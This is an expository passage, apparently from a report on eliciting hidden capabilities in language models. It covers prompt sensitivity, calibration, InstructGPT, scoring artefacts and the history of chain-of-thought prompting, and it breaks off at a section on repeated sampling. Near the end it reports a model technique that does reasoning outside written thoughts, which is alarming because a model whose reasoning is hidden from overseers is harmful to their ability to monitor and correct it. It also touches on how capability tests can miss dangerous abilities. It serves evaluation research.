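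Davis and Marcus's prompts gave newer models trouble too. In June 2022, they ran 80 prompts through an improved version of GPT-3, which succeeded on 50% on a strict marking scale, compared with 45% of the runs in 2020 (Davis and Marcus, 2022, *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*). The blogger Scott Alexander had retried only the six published failures and reported four correct answers. Davis and Marcus pointed out that retesting failures can detect improvement but not decline. For example, the newer version failed a sum about frogs on a log that GPT-3 had got right in 2020.

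### AI Dungeon as a test bed

Marcus and Davis called their own totals "essentially meaningless". They had no direct access to GPT-3, so they first tried their questions in AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of the model. They dropped every question that the game continued sensibly and kept no record of how many they dropped. The totals therefore can't show how often GPT-3 fails at everyday reasoning.

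The retest can show how well the game stood in for GPT-3. If the two had behaved alike, GPT-3 should have failed nearly every remaining prompt, but it succeeded in 45% of the runs. Gwern described this as GPT-3 solving half of the failures found through the game. The retest was part of the critics' own experiment, so it is hard to dismiss as the work of an enthusiast.

The game differed from GPT-3 in ways that matter for testing. Its developers had fine-tuned the model on text adventures, some of them badly written. The game kept only about the last 1,000 tokens of a conversation, blocked certain tokens and added text that players couldn't see. Players couldn't have it generate several answers and keep the most probable one. Gwern reported that even on the right setting, GPT-2 always generated the first response to a custom prompt, to stop people from using the game as a back door to GPT-3.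 A tester who asked one question and recorded the first reply might therefore not have been testing GPT-3.

### Hand-picked successes

The impressive examples had problems too, and *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a LessWrong discussion, listed several. Users could undo a bad reply and try again, trim the text where it went wrong, and stop at the first good result. They then shared only the interesting conversations, and readers passed on the best of those. AI Dungeon did not save the discarded attempts, so even a complete transcript showed only the version the player had kept.

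Lacker described this kind of selection in a later post, quoted by the news site Mind Matters (2020). He said people could get very creative writing from GPT-3 by trying many prompts and throwing away the less coherent results. Gwern estimated that he kept about one poem in 50 to 100 from GPT-2 and about one in three to five from GPT-3, once he had a good prompt. This suggests a large improvement between the models, but the estimate is self-reported and leaves out the prompts that failed before he found a good one.

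People in the LessWrong discussion also complained that users often didn't say which model and settings they had used. One person might report a single answer from the game and another the best of 20 from OpenAI's own interface, and both would describe their results as coming from "GPT-3". Their suggestions included a button for sharing an output with all its settings, a record of every retry, and having several people independently test prompts to see how often they worked.

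One participant replied that bad prompting distorts impressions of the model more than selection does. Selection might make a good output that occurs once in 100 tries look normal, while a bad prompt can make a good output almost impossible to get. Bad prompts can certainly have this effect, but the participant gave no measurements of how often they explained the published failures. Checking also required access to the settings, so the people Gwern told to test more carefully sometimes couldn't. OpenAI had given access to Gwern and to journalists but not to Marcus and Davis.

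### The evidence at the end of 2020

By the end of the year, Gwern, Sabeti and Cammarata had shown that several widely shared failures depended on the prompt, and the critics' own runs had shown that others depended on the settings or on the game. This refuted the view that Lacker's transcript proved what GPT-3 could not do, but it didn't show that most failures would disappear with more work. Nobody in the dispute had taken a fixed list of failures and reported how many remained after a set number of attempts.

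Marcus and Davis had good evidence that GPT-3 was unreliable. A small change in wording or settings could turn a sensible continuation into an absurd one, and users could tell the difference only if they already knew the right answer. But their broader claim, that GPT-3 had learned nothing about the world, went well beyond their evidence, since they had chosen difficult prompts and GPT-3 still succeeded nearly half the time. The unreliability mattered more to someone deciding whether to follow GPT-3's advice, while the successes, even if they took many attempts, mattered more to someone worried about what a determined user might get out of the model.

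## How format, example order and wording changed GPT-3's scores

In the 2020 dispute, people mostly compared their prompts on single questions. In 2021, several research groups kept the test questions fixed, changed one part of the prompt at a time and scored every version on a whole dataset. They found that these changes could alter scores a lot, and that a high score could be partly due to the person who chose the prompt.

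### Reordering the examples

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, had GPT-3 label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. A short version of their prompt looks like this:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The researchers compared the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to "Positive" and "Negative" as the next word and counted the more probable word as its answer. The test had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so guessing would score about 50%.

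The researchers drew ten sets of four examples and tried all 24 orders of each set on a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights. Changing the order alone could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. With one pair of examples, the model scored 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when it came second.

Adding examples did not reliably help. On a test with 14 topic labels, the first example lowered the same model's average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%. The full GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, had accuracy that varied much less on film reviews, but not on every test. On a three-label test of whether one text follows from another, it averaged 45.2% with four examples, with a standard deviation of 19.4 points across sets of examples.

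### Three biases and a correction

Zhao and colleagues traced the swings to three biases in GPT-3's answers:

- **Frequent labels.** GPT-3 tended to repeat whichever label appeared most often in the prompt. When it completed facts such as a person's birthplace, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four example answers, although repeating one was right only 24.7% of the time.
- **Recent examples.** Labels near the end of the prompt had more influence. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, the 2.7-billion-weight model labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative.
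- **Common tokens.** Words that are common on the web had a head start. On the 14-topic test, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", though both topics were equally frequent.

The result was usually a simple shift of all the probabilities towards one label. With one film-review prompt, GPT-3 gave most reviews more than a 50% probability of being positive, including many negative ones. Raising the cut-off from the standard 50% to 68% produced 94% accuracy, because the model was already assigning higher probabilities to the positive reviews than to the negative ones.

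Finding the best cut-off that way requires labelled reviews. The researchers' correction, which they called contextual calibration, doesn't:

1. Put a meaningless input such as "N/A" where the test review would go, and record the probability of each label. For the two-example prompt above, GPT-3 gave 61.8% for "Positive", which leaves 38.2% for "Negative".
2. Run the real review, and divide each label's probability by its probability for "N/A".
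3. Choose the label with the larger result.

Suppose GPT-3 gives a review 55% for "Positive" and 45% for "Negative" (invented figures). The uncorrected answer is "Positive". Dividing each label's probability by its probability for the meaningless input gives 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89 for "Positive" and 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18 for "Negative", so the corrected answer is "Negative". With two labels, this moves the cut-off for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. In general, the corrected score of label i is pᵢ / p₀ᵢ, where pᵢ is the label's original probability and p₀ᵢ is its probability for the meaningless input.

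The table gives average accuracy across different sets of examples, before and after the correction.

| Task | Weights | Examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2.7 billion | 4 | 59.1 | 79.9 |
| Film reviews | 175 billion | 4 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| News topics | 175 billion | 0 | 43.9 | 73.9 |
| News topics | 175 billion | 4 | 61.0 | 85.9 |
| Types of question | 175 billion | 8 | 45.6 | 66.9 |
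| Completing facts | 175 billion | 4 | 62.0 | 61.8 |

This is unusually clear evidence of a latent capability, because the correction adds no labelled answers and changes no weights. The information behind the extra 20 to 30 points must already have been in GPT-3's output probabilities. The news-topic rows may slightly overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers chose which three meaningless inputs to average based on results for news topics. The method also helped little where the biases were small, as with the full GPT-3 on film reviews.

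### Good orders did not carry over between models

An example order that works well on one model can work badly on another, so a tester can't count on finding a good order once and reusing it. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested four film-review examples in all 24 orders on four sizes of GPT-2 and on GPT-3. One order scored 88.7% on the GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights but 51.6% on the one with 0.8 billion. The ranking of orders by score on the 2.7-billion-weight GPT-3 had almost no correlation (0.05) with the ranking on the full model.

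The correlation is weaker evidence than the fall from 88.7% to 51.6%. The full GPT-3 scored about 94% on film reviews, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points in the main results, and when orders score so similarly, their ranking mostly reflects noise. The full model varied more on other tasks, such as telling subjective sentences from objective ones, where it averaged 71.2% with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Because of the cost, Lu and colleagues tested only 12 orders of two sets of examples on that model, so its figures are less precise than the others.

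Most of the bad orders failed in the way Zhao and colleagues had described, with the model giving nearly every input the same label. Calibration raised the scores, but the differences between orders stayed large. Lu and colleagues therefore tried to pick good orders without using labelled data. They had the model generate new inputs in the style of the examples, ran every order on those inputs, and calculated how evenly the predicted labels were spread:

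entropy = −Σ p(label) · log p(label).

An example order that leads the model to give every input the same label has an entropy of zero. Keeping the orders with high entropy raised the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2's score on film reviews from 66.8% to 81.8%, and methods of this kind gave an average relative improvement of 13% across 11 tasks. The approach relies on the true labels being fairly balanced, so it would work poorly on a test in which 95% of the right answers are "no".

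Order still matters for more recent models. *Order Matters* (2025) compared the effect of reordering examples with the effect of choosing different ones, and again found it difficult to identify orders that work well everywhere.

### Choosing a prompt with the answers in hand

Most people who reported a good few-shot score had tried several prompts and kept the best. They picked it using questions with known answers, often many more than the prompt itself contained. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, called this tuned few-shot learning. They asked how well a tester would do in "true" few-shot learning, using only the examples in the prompt.

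The main test covered 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born. Each kind had an average of about 12 wordings (for example, "The birthplace of Dante was") and five solved examples. One way to choose among the wordings was cross-validation. The tester hid the answer to one example, showed the model the other four examples, and recorded the probability it gave the hidden answer. After repeating this for all five, the tester kept the wording with which the model gave the hidden answers the highest probability. A second method scored the model on each example after showing it only the earlier ones.

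Across nine models, the wordings chosen in these ways scored 5 to 7 points below the best wording, which the researchers had identified using other labelled questions. They beat a wording picked at random, but closed only 20–40% of the gap between the average wording and the best. For the full GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for picking at random, and it sometimes picked one that scored far below average. On the smaller models, going from 5 examples to 40 brought no clear improvement.

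The same problem affected methods that fine-tune a model on a few examples. One of these, ADAPET, averaged 77.2 on SuperGLUE when researchers chose two of its settings using a large labelled set, but about 73 when they used only 32 examples. The lower score is below the published scores of the older methods that ADAPET was supposed to have outperformed.

Perez and colleagues concluded that earlier work had greatly overestimated few-shot ability. That is right if "ability" means what a user with five examples can expect to get, but less clear if it means what the model knows. Picking one wording out of 12 conveys less than four bits of information, far too little to supply hundreds of birthplaces, so the facts behind the best wording's score must have been in the weights. Part of that wording's lead may be luck, since the researchers estimated each wording's accuracy on 120 questions and the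 top score of a dozen noisy estimates tends to be too high. But the extra points depend on someone who already had the answers, so reporting only the best score credits the model with that person's search. Perez and colleagues recommend reporting every prompt considered, and counting every example used to choose one towards the number of examples in the method.

Good wordings carried over between models of similar size better than Lu and colleagues' good example orders did, possibly because a clearer task description helps many models, while the influence of the last example or two depends on the particular model.

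### Misleading instructions that worked

*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) tested whether one wording beats another because it describes the task better. It used more than 30 hand-written templates for one task, judging whether a second sentence follows from a first. Some templates gave a proper instruction, such as asking whether "we are justified in saying" the second sentence. Others gave an instruction for a different task, inserted an irrelevant remark, or contained only the two sentences.

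With 16 examples in the prompt, the full GPT-3 did about equally well with proper, misleading and irrelevant templates. It scored below 50% only when the template added no text. Without examples, it did barely better than guessing, whichever template was used. So the examples conveyed the task to GPT-3 here, and the prompt needed an instruction, but not an accurate or relevant one. Min and colleagues had likewise found that random labels did little harm as long as the prompt kept its usual form.

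T0++, a model trained on a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions, could do the task without examples. It scored 78% both with a proper instruction and with a template containing the question "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered this question correctly would have said yes every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ still scored 72% with a template that included a remark about the inflections of Middle English.

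In these runs, T0++ succeeded at judging whether one sentence follows from another but failed to follow instructions. An experimenter who had tried only the proper instruction would have seen a score of 78% and credited the instruction. Webson and Pavlick argued that ignoring the instructions could not fully explain the models' results, because each model in their few-shot experiments did worse with at least some of the bad templates. GPT-3 is a doubtful example, since the only bad template that clearly lowered its score was the empty one.

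The words used as labels had a larger effect than the instruction. ALBERT, a small model fine-tuned on 32 examples, was 22.2 points more accurate when "yes" meant that the sentence followed than when "no" did. With labels such as "cat" and "dog", many of the models' runs had trouble reaching 60% accuracy even after 64 examples.

### Training GPT-3 to follow plain requests

OpenAI then trained GPT-3 so that users would need less skill at prompting. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting models, called InstructGPT. Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these responses. The contractors then ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used another 31,000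 prompts to adjust the fine-tuned GPT-3 towards outputs that the reward model scored highly.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's outputs 85% of the time when comparing them with the original GPT-3's. This fell to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a few-shot prompt to help it follow instructions. The contractors also preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

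OpenAI's announcement described the additional training that produced InstructGPT as a way of "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to elicit through prompting alone. OpenAI reasoned that this training could teach the model little that was new because it used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training. The InstructGPT paper contains some evidence for this. InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and sometimes followed requests in other languages, though such requests were very rare in its new training data. GPT-3 could do the same tasks with more careful prompting.

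A reply to the LessWrong forum question *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model* (rpglover64, 2023) gives a small example. In it, the base GPT-3 followed a plain instruction from a simple prompt, but after a few lines it began to repeat itself and make up new questions.

The preference figures are limited evidence of what GPT-3 could already do. A model a hundredth the size of GPT-3 is unlikely to know more, so its win mainly shows that the contractors valued relevant answers to requests. The 2% argument suggests a limit on how much new knowledge the training could add, but a small amount of training can still add a specific habit or skill. The 71% result doesn't show whether a better prompt than the few-shot one used could have closed the gap.

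The training also made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several reading tests and on French-to-English translation. The researchers greatly reduced these drops by mixing some of the original kind of training back in. Someone who tests only the fine-tuned version of a model can therefore miss an ability that the base model would have shown.

### Rigid scoring and the 2025 measurements

Companies now train nearly all the models they offer to follow instructions, which might be expected to reduce prompt sensitivity. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that prompt sensitivity has largely faded, and that much of what researchers still report comes from how they score answers. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates that varied the wording of the request and the layout of the options. They scored most of the outputs in two ways. The older way used a fixed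 rule, such as comparing the probabilities of the answer options or extracting the answer by its format. In the newer way, a second language model read the question, the correct answer and the response, and judged whether the two answers meant the same thing.

Google's Gemma-2 model, with 9 billion weights, scored between 25% and 90% on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice benchmark, when its answers were graded by the fixed rule. The score depended on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the second model judged the answers, Gemma-2 averaged about 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With the wrong template, the fixed rule would therefore have given roughly the score of random guessing to a model that answered about 90% of the questions correctly.

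Carefully written fixed rules can work. On a mathematics benchmark, the rule recognised different ways of writing the same expression. The models' scores and ranking were about as stable across templates with this rule as with the judge.

People checked 600 answers per benchmark, covering 50 questions under all 12 templates. A model was either right with every template or wrong with every template on 73% of the questions overall, but on only 52% of those in GPQA Diamond. So the template still changed whether the model got many individual questions right, even where the gains and losses cancelled out in the average.

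Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, reached a very different conclusion. They put worked examples in the prompt and changed only the character that separated one example from the next, trying 30 characters such as a comma, a hash sign and a line break. These are the differences between the best and worst character on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects:

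| Model | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion weights | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 23.5 |
| Gemma-2, 9 billion weights | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 |

On a test of common sense, scores varied more for the larger version of Llama-3.1, by 40 points with 70 billion weights and 29.1 points with 8 billion. The researchers could put any of the smaller models first in the ranking by choosing the right character.

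Part of the conflict comes from the choice of statistic. The difference between the best and worst scores depends on only two of the 30 characters. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", but its average was 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8. The question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance, so most characters must have given scores fairly near the average. A tester who happened to use a question mark would still get a score far below it.

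Both teams tested the 8-billion-weight Llama-3.1 and the 9-billion-weight Gemma-2, so differences between the models explain less than one might expect. The models' training data may matter more. Instruction training includes many ways of phrasing a request, which is mostly what Hua and colleagues varied, but probably few prompts in which only a question mark separates the examples.

Scoring could explain another part of the difference between separators. An odd separator might change the form of a correct answer so that a fixed scoring rule misses it. Hua and colleagues' results make this likely enough that lower scores should not be read directly as losses of ability. Having a judge rescore the same outputs would show how large the effect is. Scoring probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though. Su and colleagues found that good separators increased the model's attention to the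 relevant parts of the prompt on a task that involved looking up words in a list of examples. Telling Qwen2.5 which separator the prompt used also raised its MMLU score by 14.2 points, although that could have improved either the answers or their format.

Rigid answer matching doesn't explain the 2021 GPT-3 results either. In the film-review test, the examples had already fixed the answer as one of two words, so the scoring couldn't miss a correct answer that was worded differently. When the examples were in a bad order, GPT-3 gave the wrong label. Matching rules became more of a problem once models were trained to reply in their own sentences, because the probability of a bare option letter is then a less reliable guide to what the model would have answered.

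Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested four models from two families and found that a single template was rarely the best or worst for every question. On average, 54% of the variation in results on individual questions came from the interaction between template and question, and on some tasks it was above 70%. A benchmark with thousands of questions can average most of this out. But a test of a dangerous ability may have only a few dozen tasks, and a model could fail one of them with the tester's template and succeed with another template that has the same average score.

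## Step-by-step reasoning, from AI Dungeon to chain-of-thought prompting

In July 2020, players of AI Dungeon and other early users of GPT-3 found that the model could do sums it usually got wrong if a character in a conversation worked through them one step at a time. Reordering the examples in a prompt or changing its labels affects which answer a model gives, but the model still has to answer at once. Writing out steps first also lets the model do more computation before it answers.

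### Sums explained by fictional characters

GPT-3 failed most multiplication problems when asked directly, even with examples in the prompt. Gwern's page *NN Inner Monologue* describes how users got around this by writing a dialogue in which the player asks a character to solve the problem step by step.

His *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* collects some of the earliest cases. Several come from 4chan, an anonymous message board, where players talked to Holo, a wolf goddess from a Japanese fantasy series, and did arithmetic with Lilly, a character from the romance game *Katawa Shoujo*. On 17 July, the Twitter user kleptid reported that teaching GPT-3 to check possible answers one after another also seemed to work. Another user, blixt, had GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses.

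The characters probably helped because GPT-3 was a base model. After a list of questions with short answers, the most likely continuation is another short answer. When someone in a story asks a patient, clever character to explain a sum, an explanation is more likely to follow.

Zachary Robertson, another early user, tried to get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by recursion, which means solving a problem by repeatedly reducing it to a smaller version of itself. He told the model that the method had two steps and asked what they were. GPT-3 explained the first step badly, then recovered after further prompting. To carry out the method, Robertson used two copies of GPT-3, one to return the first number in the list and the other to keep a running total. The copies could do simple additions but struggled with large ones, and he had to retry two replies that weren't answers.

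Robertson did much of the work himself. He decided to use two steps, corrected the model's explanation and ran the two copies together. He said the prompts were hard to find and that he almost gave up several times. A reader who pasted Robertson's opening question into AI Dungeon got a useless reply about counting the items and finding the one at the top of the list. Robertson answered that the reader had stopped too early and should have kept explaining. Another reader warned that people would mostly share the conversations in which the human's contribution was hardest to see.

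These conversations are good evidence that GPT-3 could carry out individual steps and use the results of earlier ones, but they don't show how often it would succeed without a skilled person guiding it. The AI Dungeon cases are also weaker evidence about the original GPT-3, because the game ran on a fine-tuned version.

### Did the laboratories get the idea from the players?

Gwern thinks researchers repeatedly "rediscovered" the method after 2020, first at EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, and then in several academic papers. In April 2026, Alex Reisner brought the players' role to a wider audience with an article in *The Atlantic* titled *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*.

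In an online argument about how the method spread, one participant doubted that it came from AI Dungeon. Anyone who wanted a model to do mathematics would try having it write out its working, the participant thought, and people inside laboratories had discussed this many times. The participant believed the method became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it. Others replied that several sources had traced the idea to AI Dungeon and that only a small group had known about it for a long time.

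The dated posts show that players and other users were publicly using the method with GPT-3 in July 2020, well over a year before the best-known papers, but they don't show that the researchers who wrote those papers had seen them. Gwern's directory also includes a 2017 paper by Ling and colleagues, *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, about training a system to solve and explain algebra problems. The idea of having a machine write out its working therefore predated 2020. The players found that a general language model would do it without further training if the prompt set up the right situation.

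The idea could also have spread through published work. Reynolds and McDonell, whose translation experiments had raised GPT-3's zero-shot scores, recommended in their 2021 paper that users have a model reason before it gives a verdict. Until then, people had shared advice about prompting mostly on blogs and social media. No one in the argument gave direct evidence of how any particular laboratory got the idea, so a mixture of independent discovery and word of mouth seems most likely.

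### Scratchpads for addition and computer programs

Late in 2021, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues studied the method systematically in *Show Your Work*. They observed that language models did well on tasks they could do "in one pass", such as generating realistic text, but struggled with tasks that can require any number of steps, such as adding long numbers or working out what a program does when it runs. They had models write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before giving the final answer.

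Addition shows why this might help. To add 4,387 and 2,615 on paper, a person starts from the right:

| Column | Sum, including the carry | Write | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7 + 5 = 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Tens | 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 3 + 6 + 1 = 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 7 | – |

The answer is 7,002. A model that has to answer immediately writes from left to right, so it must produce the 7 first. But the first digit is 7 rather than 6 only because of a carry that started in the ones column, so the model must work out all the carries before it writes anything. With a scratchpad, it can write the columns in the order a person would calculate them, and each line needs only a one-digit sum and the carry from the line above.

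The same approach works for running a program. Suppose a program sets *x* to 3 and then twice replaces *x* with 2*x* + 1. A model can write that *x* is 3, then 7, then 15, and give the last value as the answer. Without writing these values, it has to keep track of every change internally.

Nye and colleagues found that scratchpads "dramatically improve" performance on tasks ranging from long addition to the execution of arbitrary programs. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, notes that they used both fine-tuning and few-shot prompts, which provide different evidence about latent abilities. A model fine-tuned on thousands of worked additions may have learned the procedure from them, so its success shows that written steps make the procedure easier to learn. Few-shot prompting doesn't change the weights, so the model must already have been able to do the small calculations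 and follow a demonstrated procedure, although the examples could still have supplied the procedure itself.

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the scratchpad as a working memory in which later steps can reuse stored results. It also notes that the scratchpad gets longer as the computation does, and that a long one can be hard for models to use reliably. Another limit it identifies is that writing down a step does not verify it.

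### Chain-of-thought examples

In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google applied the idea to problems in ordinary language. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* called the intermediate steps a chain of thought.

Wei and colleagues put the reasoning between the question and the answer in each example of a few-shot prompt. One example asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. A normal example would give only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought version includes the steps first: Roger started with 5 balls, the cans contain 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. After examples like this, the model tends to write its own steps before answering a new question.

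Wei and colleagues reported that these prompts improved the performance of three large language models on arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic tasks. Their most prominent result came from PaLM, a Google base model with 540 billion weights. With just eight chain-of-thought examples in its prompt, PaLM set a new record on GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren.

The earlier record belonged to a system OpenAI built in 2021. OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-3 on such problems and trained a second model, the verifier, to rate its solutions. The system generated several solutions to a problem and chose the one the verifier rated highest. OpenAI reported that this system was nearly twice as accurate as a fine-tuned GPT-3 without the verifier. On a sample of the problems, the system scored 55%, while a small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%.

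PaLM beat this system without any training on the problems. The comparison shows how much a tester could get from a good prompt, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the chain of thought, because PaLM also had about three times as many weights as GPT-3. The comparisons between prompts on the same model are better evidence of that effect. PaLM's record score also doesn't show what the original GPT-3 could have scored with the same eight examples.

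### "Let's think step by step"

Worked examples leave open the possibility that the prompt taught the model how to solve the problems. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues (2022) avoided this by using no examples and adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to induce the model to write out its reasoning. As *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) observes, such simple instructions made chain-of-thought prompting easy to use, since nobody had to write worked solutions for each new kind of task.

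The sentence contains no arithmetic and no hint about which operations to use. If a model solves a problem only when the sentence is added, the tester can't have supplied the method through the prompt. Success with this sentence is therefore better evidence that the model already had a procedure for the task than success with a few-shot prompt.

However, Kojima and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow requests. By 2022, people used the name "GPT-3" for both the original base model and later versions that OpenAI had trained further on instructions or code. Some of the credit for InstructGPT's success may therefore belong to its additional training, which Gwern lists as one of the ways to induce step-by-step answers. The original GPT-3 might have continued the same prompt with something other than a solution.

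The cleanest test of the original GPT-3 would have been to give it the same set of problems with and without a request for steps. The 2020 conversations used the right model, at least on OpenAI's interface, but lacked this kind of control. The best-known results from Wei and colleagues and from Kojima and colleagues were better controlled but came from other models. Together, the conversations and papers make it likely that direct questions had underestimated GPT-3's arithmetic ability, but they don't give a good estimate of how much.

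### How writing adds computation

GPT-3 and similar models pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer does one round of calculation, using the results from the layer below for that token and earlier ones. Results never pass back down the stack, so a model with *L* layers can do at most *L* rounds of calculation in sequence before it picks its first output token.

A longer prompt doesn't change this limit. It gives the model more tokens to process in parallel, but the longest chain of dependent calculations is still *L* rounds. Some sums and puzzles need more dependent steps than the model has learned to fit into one pass through its layers.

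Writing gets around the limit because each new token goes back in at the bottom of the stack. If the model writes *k* tokens of working before its answer, the longest possible sequence becomes

*L* × (*k* + 1).

A model that writes 50 tokens first can therefore do up to 51 times as many sequential rounds of calculation as one that answers immediately. This is an upper limit, since most of those tokens may contribute little to the calculation. Li and colleagues (2024) developed the point mathematically in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (transformers are the type of neural network GPT-3 is).

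Gwern speculates that this also explains why models did not show their working by default. GPT-3 had no internal memory that it could update while working on a problem, so it had to use its own output instead. But people rarely write out every step of their thinking, and a base model imitates what people write, so it would answer immediately and guess wrong. The web does contain many worked solutions to homework problems, so it might be more precise to say that a bare question doesn't look like the beginning of one.

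On this account, a request for steps indicates what kind of text to write, as the plain "French:" and "English:" labels did for translation, and also lets the model do calculations that don't fit into a single pass. Better wording alone could not make those calculations possible if the model still had to answer immediately.

### Why small models gained little

Gwern uses a toy model to illustrate the effect of more reliable steps. Suppose a problem takes *n* steps, the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the answer. If mistakes are independent, the probability of a correct answer is *pⁿ*. For five steps, this is 59% when *p* is 90% and 95% when *p* is 99%.

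| Chance of getting each step right | 1 step | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | less than 0.1% |
| 70% | 70% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

A model that gets 90% of steps right can do six steps before it is more likely than not to have made a mistake, while one that gets 99% right can do 68. Writing out the steps helps because it turns one hard task into several easier ones, which raises the chance of getting each step right. Gwern estimates that getting the same improvement from a larger model with the plain prompt might take more than ten times the scale.

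The table also suggests why small models gained little. A model that improves from 50% to 70% accuracy per step still fails most five-step problems. Asking for steps can even lower a model's score. Suppose a model guesses the right answer 20% of the time when it has to answer immediately. On a five-step problem, working through the steps is better only if *p*⁵ is above 0.2, so *p* must be above about 72%. At 60% per step, the model's score would fall from 20% to 8%.

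Gwern adds that small models may also fail to understand the prompt. He estimates that the method starts to work at more than 80 billion weights, and Wei and colleagues likewise found that the ability emerges in "sufficiently large" models. In the toy model, each step gets gradually more reliable, but the score on long problems stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly, even though nothing changes suddenly inside the network.

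This can hide progress from a tester. Gwern uses the term "hidden scaling" for cases where larger models score higher with written steps but no higher with a plain prompt. GPT-3 had shown a similar pattern on rotated words, where scores barely improved with model size unless the prompt included examples.

The size threshold applies to prompting rather than to written steps in general. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), Hsieh and colleagues reported that smaller models trained on reasoning steps could outperform larger language models. Training can make a small model more reliable at the particular steps a task needs, and the model no longer has to infer from a prompt what the tester wants.

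The toy model leaves out several things that matter in practice. Mistakes are often related, because a language model that misunderstands a question will probably get several steps wrong for the same reason. Some mistakes don't affect the answer, and the model may notice one and correct it. Testers can also sample several chains of thought and take the most common answer, which reduces the effect of occasional mistakes.

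### Models that write out their reasoning by default

According to Gwern, developers routinely trained models on step-by-step reasoning by 2023, and this had brought large improvements. Since 2024, companies have offered "reasoning models", which they train to write a long chain of thought before answering a difficult question, so the user no longer has to know a special phrase. Early results with these models included gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions a general-purpose OpenAI model that solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt in May 2026.

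Researchers still disagree about whether this process counts as "reasoning". A team at Apple argued that it was an illusion, because the models' accuracy collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. For elicitation, it matters more whether the written steps improve the answers. A model that solves a problem only after writing a chain of thought has still solved it, even if the chain poorly describes how it did so. But the Apple team's criticism does matter for predicting which problems the model will solve next.

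Training models to write steps by default has made it harder to measure the effect of asking for them. Maini (2025), in *Reverse Engineering a Phase Change in GPT's Training Data*, examined how this kind of text became more common in OpenAI's models between June 2023 and August 2025, and why even models without a special reasoning mode had started "thinking out loud". If a model already writes steps, adding "Let's think step by step" should change little even if the steps are important, because both answers would include them. To measure their value, a tester would have to make the model answer immediately.

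Written steps also help more on some tasks than on others. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (2024), by Sprague and colleagues, found that chain of thought helps mainly on mathematics and symbolic reasoning. This fits the serial computation explanation, since those tasks often require many steps that depend on each other, while recalling a fact usually doesn't. Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Mind Your Step (By Step)* that chain of thought can reduce performance on tasks where people also do worse when they stop to think. A tester who asks for steps on every task could therefore miss an ability that the model shows when it answers directly.

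Some newer designs may let models do more of this work without writing it down. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of written thoughts. In general, a recurrent-depth model runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces the next token, so it can do more calculations in sequence than its number of layers would suggest, even when it writes nothing. A tester who forbade such a model to write out its steps could not assume that a problem with many dependent steps was out of its reach, because the model would not be limited to the single pass that GPT-3 had.

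## Repeated sampling and the measurement of coding and mathematics ability

With the prompt and weights fixed, testers can still change how they sample answers from the model's probabilities, how many they sample, and how they choose among them. On programming tests, these choices have more than doubled a model's score.

### Why the most probable text is often poor

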